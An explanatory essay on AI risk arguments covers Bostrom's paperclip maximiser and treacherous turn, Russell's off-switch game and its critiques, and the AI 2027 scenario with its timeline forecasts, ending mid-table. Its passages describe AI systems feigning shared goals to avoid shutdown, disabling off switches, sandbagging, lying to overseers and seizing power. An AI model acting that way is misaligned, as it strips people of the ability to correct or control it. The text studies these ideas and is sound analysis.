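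The speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence affects how many projects get there together. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is big enough for complete world domination. Suppose it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence, and the nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and can then disable the rival project. A six-month lead is plausible. Bostrom finds that in six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the runner-up arrived between one month and five years after the winner.

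What the winner does next depends on its goals, and the orthogonality thesis implies that these need not include anything people value. Bostrom's reason for expecting a bad goal is programmers' haste. A program that counts digits of pi is easier to write than one that measures human flourishing, so a team in a hurry might well choose something like the first. A machine with such a goal would still have reason to protect itself and gather resources, a tendency Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. People might threaten it, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. The result could easily be humanity's rapid extinction.

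Bostrom words this conclusion carefully. He calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", soon admits to "some loose ends in this reasoning", and phrases the chapter's title as a question: "Is the default outcome doom?" In the preface he writes, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," and adds in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." The computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in a review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), that Bostrom never commits to a probability. Davis had to estimate it from the tone, and guessed at least one half.

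Some of the alarm around *Superintelligence* came from Bostrom himself. Near the end of the book, he compares humanity, faced with an intelligence explosion, to small children playing with a bomb. *The Observer* used the line as a headline in 2016 but left out his caveat, on the next page, that the explosion might be many decades away.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known examples are of what he calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies its stated goal in a way that its programmers did not intend. A superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If told to make people happy, it could put electrodes into their brains' pleasure centres. *Superintelligence 12* notes that the idea is very old, since genies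 are famous for it and King Midas had similar problems.

Bostrom first used the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal, as an example of how arbitrary a goal could be. A few pages later, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. In the 2014 book, the AI manages production in a factory, and somebody has given it the goal of maximising output.

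The obvious repair is to ask for fewer paperclips, and Bostrom goes through several versions of it:

- **At least a million.** The machine can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it keeps going in case it has miscounted.
- **Exactly a million.** It stops making paperclips, but counts and inspects them again and again, and builds more computers to look for mistakes it might have made.
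- **Between 999,000 and 1,001,000.** The target is wider, but the machine still can't be certain of having hit it.
- **Any plan with a 95% chance of success.** The first such plan to occur to the machine may be the one that takes over everything.

The first three failures require a machine that will use unlimited resources for a tiny gain in certainty. A machine that also weighed the downsides of acting would stop. Bostrom allows for this by exempting goals that penalise large effects on the world. He claims only that it is much easier to convince yourself you have found a solution than to find one.

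The paperclip example supports the fairly narrow point that almost any goal, if a powerful enough machine pursues it without limit, puts that machine in competition with people for the things they need. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips suit this purpose because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carries no emotional weight.

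The argument behind Bostrom's paperclip example works equally well with other open-ended goals. In another of his examples, a machine turns the solar system into computers to settle a problem in mathematics. Some people misread the paperclip example as a prediction that a company will order too many paperclips, and reply that no company would be so foolish. The factory version invites this mistake because somebody in it really has asked for paperclips.

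The other misreading is that the machine must be too stupid to know what its owner meant. Bostrom answers, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." It would still pursue the goal it has, and would use its knowledge of the programmers' wishes mainly to pretend to share them, so that they didn't switch it off. A tax lawyer can likewise know what a legislature intended and still look for the loophole.

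The paperclip example soon reached the headlines. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips* opens by saying that, as doomsday scenarios go, this one does not sound terribly frightening. In its retelling, the AI "decides" to amass paperclips. This wording leaves out the mistake the story is about, which is that the programmers gave the AI the wrong goal.

The game designer Frank Lantz made a better joke of Bostrom's paperclip example in *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game in which the player is the machine. The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip and ends by using up the universe. Humanity disappears along the way, but not because the machine hates people. Lantz kept the mechanism Bostrom described, which most films about AI have failed to do.

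Most short versions of the paperclip example leave out the premises that make the machine dangerous. A factory computer with the goal of making paperclips is no great threat if somebody can unplug it. It threatens everyone only if it becomes far more capable than its makers and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom spends several chapters on whether that could happen before he mentions the factory. People who hear only about the paperclips miss the most disputed part of the argument and have little reason to take the danger seriously.

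### What scientists objected to at the time

Davis thought the opening chapters were the best survey of their subject he had seen. He objected first to the case for a rapid takeoff, which he argued depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, as Bostrom's equations do. Davis also argued that making a machine ten times faster only saves time, because the slower machine can do the same work if its owner waits. This is true, but saving time is what matters in a race between rival projects.

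Davis is more persuasive on the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans mastery of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might have as much power over us as we have over mice, or it might have only as much as an elephant has over a mouse.

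Davis's main disagreement was about ethics, which he considered one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that could manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he couldn't see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whose preferences the machine couldn't manipulate, and telling it not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He meant this as a minimum standard, enough to stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving anyone.

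Bostrom expects trouble largely because of timing. Nobody can give human values to a machine that is too simple to represent them. By the time it is clever enough to understand them, it may already have other goals and a reason to protect those goals from change. The two men therefore disagree about whether a machine would understand human values early enough for that to be useful.

Davis also recommended an off switch that the machine cannot reach, perhaps one that triggers a small grenade. That is a sensible precaution for a robot, but it helps less with software that can copy itself to other computers. Somebody must also know when to use the switch, and a misaligned machine may behave well until nobody can stop it, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Davis accepted that something can always go wrong, and had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.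 Although he was a sceptic, he was willing to go further than Bostrom on that point, and he criticised Bostrom for treating near-omnipotent machines as an inevitable part of our future.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, to arrive. Eighty answered, and Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016.

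| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the headline, experts did not think it was a threat to humanity.

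Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that November. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", but he was worried. Bostrom's timeline was also compatible with that answer. Dafoe and Russell added that in the expert survey Bostrom used, more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

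They were right about the main point, because Etzioni's headline follows from his numbers only if a danger more than 25 years away is no danger, and he did not defend that premise. The poll is still informative about urgency. No respondent expected superintelligence within a decade, and a quarter thought it would never come, so a newspaper reader who believed that scientists expected it soon was mistaken.

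### How the book has aged

In many of Bostrom's examples, a programmer writes the AI's goal in code. He points out that programming languages have no built-in word for happiness, so a definition would have to end in mathematical operators and memory addresses. He calls it hopeless to write out human values this way, and spends much of a chapter on alternatives, such as reinforcement learning and machines that work out people's values from evidence. The picture of a programmer typing in a goal is dated, but the retellings made it cruder by keeping the examples and leaving out that chapter.

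Current systems learn largely from human text, so they can describe what most people would object to long before they are powerful enough to take over anything. This weakens Bostrom's argument about timing and supports Davis. No machine could have applied Davis's test in 2014, but a chatbot can now make a reasonable guess at what Abraham Lincoln would have disapproved of. The argument from hasty programmers has held up less well, because the quickest way to build a capable system turned out to involve a lot of human language, and no leading company trains its models with calculating digits of pi as their only goal.

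The distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it still applies to modern language models. The agents that tried to break into Hugging Face were trying to complete a task, although a modern language model can easily explain why a break-in is wrong. The argument about the treacherous turn also still holds, since a machine that has read a great deal about people should be better at telling them what they hope to hear. The new training methods do not refute the orthogonality thesis either.

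The step from possible bad goals to likely ones needs new support from evidence about what training does. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) restates the argument in this form before listing the holes she sees in it. In her version, machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it, so the argument no longer depends on a programmer's badly worded instruction. But critics can now ask for experimental evidence, whereas Bostrom could offer only thought experiments.

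One of the causes Bostrom gave for a rapid takeoff no longer applies. He imagined a machine that reached roughly human ability before it had read very much, and then absorbed the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Today's models are trained on huge amounts of text before they reach that level, so that jump is no longer available. He also thought a program running on a single PC could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, but one already running on an expensive supercomputer could not. Leading models are closer to the second case. AI that helps to improve AI remains a possible cause of very rapid growth, and Bostrom's ratio of effort to recalcitrance is still a good way to describe the disagreement about it. People who expect an explosion think effort will rise faster than recalcitrance, while doubters think the remaining improvements will get harder to find.

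A single winner also looks less certain now that several companies have models of similar ability. This is only partly reassuring, because a small gap, like the six-month lead in Bostrom's example, can become decisive if progress speeds up near the end. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues still take the idea of a single winner seriously in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. They call it the "dominance doctrine", the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority.

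Bostrom now puts more weight on the harm of going without superintelligence. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would live for if AI solved their practical problems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die of age or disease. Counting only the interests of those people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

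Bostrom's position has changed less than it seems. In 2003 he had already concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". The 2014 book has a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", and that perspective likewise counts only people who already exist. Much of the case for speed depends on this restriction, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. On the last page of *Superintelligence*, where he takes an impersonal view instead, Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority.

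## Stuart Russell's Human Compatible (2019)

Stuart Russell, who responded to Etzioni's poll, is much more respected among computer scientists than Bostrom is. He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the existence of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. Russell wrote the book for a general audience, but he also hoped to make specialists rethink how they design AI. His main proposal rests on a theorem that he and three colleagues had already published.

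### Midas and the coffee

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Russell uses the story to illustrate what happens when machines pursue exactly the objective their makers gave them, but the makers left out something they cared about. In one of his modern versions, a machine gives everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. Thorstad later put much the same case to GPT-4o.

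Russell's other famous image, a robot told to fetch coffee, illustrates instrumental convergence: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the robot is clever enough and has no other aim, it has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell cites HAL as an example, and adds that the astronaut would have lost if HAL had really been superintelligent.

Russell is less careful with a real-life example. He argues that social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, which often means more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, without qualification.

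### Machines that don't know what people want

Midas's mistake is possible only if somebody gives the machine a fixed objective. Russell calls this approach the standard model of AI. He wants to replace it with machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He uses "preferences" to mean everything a person would care about when choosing between two complete future lives.

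Part of the method, inverse reinforcement learning, already existed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. A robot that watches Russell in the morning should learn that he wants coffee, without adopting drinking coffee as its own goal.

People also act differently when they know a robot is learning from them, so Russell models the two together in what he calls an assistance game. In his example, Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie the robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Together, a paperclip and a staple are worth $1 to Harriet, but Robbie doesn't know how much each is worth. Suppose she values a staple at 52¢. On her own, she would make two staples. With Robbie watching,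 that choice would lead to 92 staples, worth $47.84, while making one of each would lead to 51 of each, worth $51. So she makes one of each, and Robbie correctly infers that she values the two almost equally.

A robot that only watches people go about their business may never become certain of their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when every action that suits a person's real goal would suit some other goal equally well, seeing the person take such an action leaves the robot uncertain about the real goal, however rational the person is.

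### The off-switch game

The theorem comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot has a plan that is worth *U* to a human, where a negative *U* means harm. The robot wants what is best for the human but doesn't know *U*, so it averages over the values it considers possible, written E[ ]. It has three options:

- carry out the plan without asking, worth E[*U*]
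- switch itself off, worth 0
- propose the plan and let the human decide, worth E[max(*U*, 0)]

The last expression assumes the human judges correctly, allowing the plan when *U* is positive and switching the robot off when *U* is negative. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either alternative. If the robot thinks the plan might help and might harm, deferring is strictly better than both.

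In the book, Robbie is thinking of booking Harriet an expensive hotel. He considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, and the average value when she agrees is 30, so asking is worth 18.

To see what happens when the human makes mistakes, suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −20, and compare a human who always judges correctly with one who makes the wrong choice 30% of the time.

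| Chance of +10 | Chance of −20 | Act | Switch off | Defer, no errors | Defer, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 5.7 |

When the plan has a 0.6 probability of being good, the robot defers even to the fallible human, but at 0.9 it acts without permission. The human would wrongly block a good plan 30% of the time, so the expected gain from deferring is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. The human would also wrongly allow a bad plan 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6. Deferring is therefore worth 5.7, and acting without permission is worth 7. At a probability of 0.9, the robot stops deferring once the human's error rate passes about 18%.

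A flat error rate is a little unfair to people, who usually take more care when more is at stake. The human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model does too. Such a person who misjudges the +10 plan 30% of the time would misjudge the −20 plan only about 16% of the time. Deferring is then worth 6.0, still less than 7.

For a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

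advantage of deferring = *σ*² × (how steeply the human's approval rises with *U*) − |*μ*| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

A robot is more likely to defer to a human when it is less certain what the human wants, and when the human's choices track what is good for them. But a designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. A later model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), confirms that when people are fallible, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

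### What Russell tells his readers

Russell is open about most of this. He warns that assuming a human is rational is like an engineer assuming a beam is perfectly rigid, and probably much worse. He explains that Robbie has nothing to gain from asking once he is certain, and will ask less often if questions annoy Harriet. He also says Robbie should defer less to a Harriet who makes mistakes, and should ignore her entirely if he is a self-driving car on the freeway and she is two years old. He gives no numbers for this, so a reader could easily miss that the failure is ordinary and can happen with an adult who is wrong three times in ten.

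He also calls the phrase "provably beneficial" an "aspiration rather than a promise". He is bolder elsewhere. He opens the chapter on his approach by stating that there is a solution, and later says he is confident that the link between uncertainty and deference will hold despite complications.

The two chapters on the proposal leave out an important condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the top row of the table, a robot that could learn *U* perfectly this way would get 6, compared with 1.8 for deferring to the fallible human. Russell expects machines to have many such sources, and one of his reasons for optimism is that they can learn about preferences from the vast human record of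 books, films and broadcasts. Many readers would have second thoughts about the off switch if they knew about this condition.

### Mistakes the robot cannot see

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by MIRI, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers make an error. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, was the original name for an assistance game. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, in which case the robot thinks the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

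A robot with this fault prefers the risky plan whatever it learns about the human, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, with a loss of 50 each time, so the average loss is 2.5. Since the best possible outcome is worth only 2, people would do better not to use the robot at all.

If the robot is programmed to obey shutdown orders without weighing them up, the human achieves an average of 0.9. But when Carey gave the faulty robot a way to avoid the situation in which the button worked, the robot used it. He recommended a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

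The theorem doesn't cover Carey's case because it requires the robot to have the right beliefs about the human's preferences, given the evidence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts his result. In the book, Russell advises never ruling out any logically possible preference. A robot that allowed for a wrong sign in its own code would have some reason to listen. Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, with no bugs in the code that handles the uncertainty. Carey's argument is stronger, since people most need an off switch for the mistakes nobody thought of.

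Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds problems even when the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable. The theorem resembles an older one by I. J. Good, who showed that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker foreseeably worse off. Good's proof requires the decision-maker to be certain it will update its beliefs correctly. But exact updating is often too hard to compute, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own workings. A robot designed to be especially careful about worst cases may also prefer not to learn something, in case the evidence misleads it.

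The robot might also mishear the answer. Neth describes a robot that thinks a hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the robot confuses "yes" with "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking.

### When the robot has learned enough

Russell says that Robbie, the robot, will eventually stop deferring to Harriet as he learns more. This is harmless if he has learned her real preferences, because she would never want to stop him. But if she values paperclips at 12¢ and Robbie has considered only values between 25¢ and 75¢, he will become ever more certain that the answer is 25¢ and will stop asking. Similarly, if he has never considered that she might care about the colour of the sky, he will turn it orange for even a slight benefit to the climate.

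Yudkowsky and MIRI think that this possibility undermines the whole proposal. Their objection goes by the name of "fully updated deference". A robot that is unsure what people want can resist being switched off, keep studying them until there is nothing more worth learning, and then act on its conclusions. If its method of interpreting people is wrong, so are the conclusions, and uncertainty along the way doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange about it. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.)

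Russell replied that a robot which starts with broad enough beliefs should never become certain of something completely wrong. He saw no problem with the robot only continuing to observe, provided this is guaranteed to be harmless. If there is any risk of harm, he argued, the robot again has a reason to ask permission. He added that a robot whose final estimate of human preferences was 0.1% off might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they would manage alone.

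Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it can predict this and protect itself in advance. He expects any rule for learning preferences that people now know how to write to end up far from real human values.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a robot that settles on the wrong view of what people want won't let them correct it, but they disagree about how likely that is. Russell's 99.9% figure depends on a small error in the robot's values doing little damage, yet elsewhere in the book he warns that a machine will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. Yudkowsky doesn't prove that every rule would fail so badly. The exchange does show that a robot's uncertainty about human values, which is meant to make it defer to people, protects least against errors in the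 learning method itself.

### Language models

It isn't obvious how to build Russell's design into a language model. The robot in the off-switch game has an explicit list of possible human preferences, with a probability for each, and uses those probabilities to compare its options. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, clearly corresponds to this procedure. In the 2022 exchange, Russell accepted that researchers didn't know how to make deep learning systems play assistance games. But he objected to extending this to all AI, since future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

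Russell described something similar in the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026). He said that large language models seem intelligent to many people but are reaching their limits, so the next generation uses them as one building block alongside classical algorithms that search through possible lines of thought. Rapid progress since then has weakened his claim that the models are reaching their limits. The reasoning models now in use mostly write out their own working, so they don't have a separate planner whose objective designers could make uncertain.

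Language models have nevertheless solved part of Russell's problem. In one of his examples, a robot told to fetch coffee crosses two hundred miles of desert to get it, a mistake that current models would seldom make. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Russell's passage on Midas and argues that people can now convey what they want to a computer. They can, but Midas also had a second problem, which was that the magic did not stop when he changed his mind.

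Training on human text also brings a problem that the coffee example warns against, in which a machine adopts human desires as its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, suggests that a model trained to predict what people write may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitation.

Russell argues that if human approval is the reward, a capable machine will learn to control the people who give it. In an assistance game, his proposed alternative, approval is only evidence of what people want, so the machine would gain nothing by faking it. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and one result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a mild version of the problem Russell describes, in systems far less powerful than those he had in mind.

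In 2019 Russell hoped that commercial pressure would favour machines that ask before acting. He suggested that a household robot that cooked the family cat for the children's dinner could put its whole industry out of business. He also feared that companies in a race would cut corners on safety. By February 2026 he had compared the AI race to Russian roulette and warned that it could risk human extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

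## The scenario AI 2027 (2025)

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, with a plot driven by a race like the one Russell fears. It appeared online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had written a similar story about the years to 2026, in which he got many things wrong but correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

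### The plot and its two endings

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 they do much of its coding. In mid-2026 the Chinese government pools the work of the country's AI companies, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. Agent-3 follows in March and codes better than any human. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research too.

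Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training has taught it to value succeeding at tasks and making AI more capable, and it treats safety rules as obstacles, as a chief executive might treat regulations. When OpenBrain asks it to help align the next model, it plans to align that model to itself instead. Researchers notice that adding noise to the networks of Agent-4 copies makes them better at some alignment work, as if the model had been holding back. In October the news leaks, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is close behind, at which point the reader picks an ending.

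In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the trust of politicians and makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of their factories and solar panels. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been lying and replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small group controls the most powerful technology in history. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither course.

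The plot keeps nearly all of Carlsmith's premises. OpenBrain has strong incentives to build the system, the bad goals come from training, the machine behaves well until it can win, and competition stops people from correcting the problem. The machine kills people without hating them. The story can't convey Carlsmith's probabilities, because each event in a story either happens or doesn't.

### How far it spread

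By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 watched their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By that June, a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views. These figures don't measure how many people read the very long document to the end. Policy specialists heard about it early, for example through Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), which the legal website Lawfare released twelve days after the scenario came out.

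Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. The summary also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. The scenario is fiction, but it comes with five research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security.

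### How the forecast works

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the scenario's supplement on timelines, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as an AI that would let the company run thirty agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent would work thirty times as fast as the best engineer.

The simpler of their two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded on 80% of tasks that take a person about that long. The forecast then goes as follows:

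1. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central guess is ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic's is a month and a half.
2. Choose how long the horizon currently takes to double. They settle on 4.5 months, between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward.
3. Choose the shape of the trend. Lifland gives a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more.
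4. Add about four months for making the system cheap and fast, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research, by a factor that reaches 8.5 in Lifland's central estimate.
6. Draw the uncertain quantities at random from their ranges, many times over, and record the date each time.

The second method, which Lifland trusts more, starts from the point when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for each remaining obstacle, such as three months for handling large codebases and six for working without outside feedback.

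Lifland's median was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. After allowing for things the models left out, he estimated 2030. Jurkovic estimated 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 2033. In the story it happens in March 2027, earlier than any of these estimates.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The assumption that doublings keep getting shorter matters a great deal. If the first takes 4.5 months and each takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the time for all of them is

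4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Going from 15 minutes of work to a month and a half takes about 10 doublings, and reaching ten years takes about 16.3. The table shows how much the result depends on the 10% figure, before the adjustments in steps 4 and 5.

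| Each doubling is shorter by | Horizon becomes infinite after | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 45 months | 73 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic expect shorter doublings mainly because long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a one-month project may need little more skill to manage a two-month one. That is plausible, but it doesn't give a figure of 10%, which the original model used without any range.

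### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes on forums as "titotal" published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the 45-month limit does not depend on the starting point. If AI could at first manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, about sixty billion times shorter than the model's starting point, it would need about 36 extra doublings to reach ten years of work. Because the later doublings are so short, the model would still have it get there in 44.8 months instead of 36.9.

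Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. By that rule, the 15-nanosecond machine would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This removes the absurdity, but the result then depends entirely on the doubling time at 15 minutes and the rate at which it shrinks. Lifland also compared the curve with his own intuitions about coding projects and found that it speeds up too early, while the tasks are still short.

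titotal also ran the model backwards. The faster-than-exponential version fitted METR's results for older models badly, and the model implied that AI research had once gone more slowly than it would have with no AI at all. The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI should have been speeding up research by a factor of 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing it moved the median back nine months and made the faster-than-exponential curve fit the past much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the good fit down largely to luck, because they had not run this test before publishing.

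A graph on the website had separate problems. It appeared to show the model's forecast but came from a simpler formula, in which each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, and that code also had a bug. titotal also complained that the "seemingly-rigorous research" had helped the story spread, and showed that several very different curves fit the same data, including some that reach a superhuman coder within a year and one that never does. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed about the curves, but replied that people choosing a career or a policy have to assume something about timing, and that a flawed model is better than none.

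They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After they made both critics' corrections and a few others they had found themselves, Lifland's median by the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and they dropped RE-Bench from their next model. A median that moves by 27 months when outsiders check the work was not precise enough to justify naming a month. But a 30% chance is still high for an event this important, and titotal's critique does not show that it should be much lower.

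### Later forecasts

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, lists the two men's successive median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
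| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder and is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

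In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had added two methods that rely less on METR's time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates. A reader commented that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now less than two and a half years away, and Lifland did not dispute it. That puts the median before March 2029, close to where it was when *AI 2027* came out. The new forecasts assume that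 nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### The record so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. It also went through particular predictions:

| In the story | By August 2026 |
|---|---|
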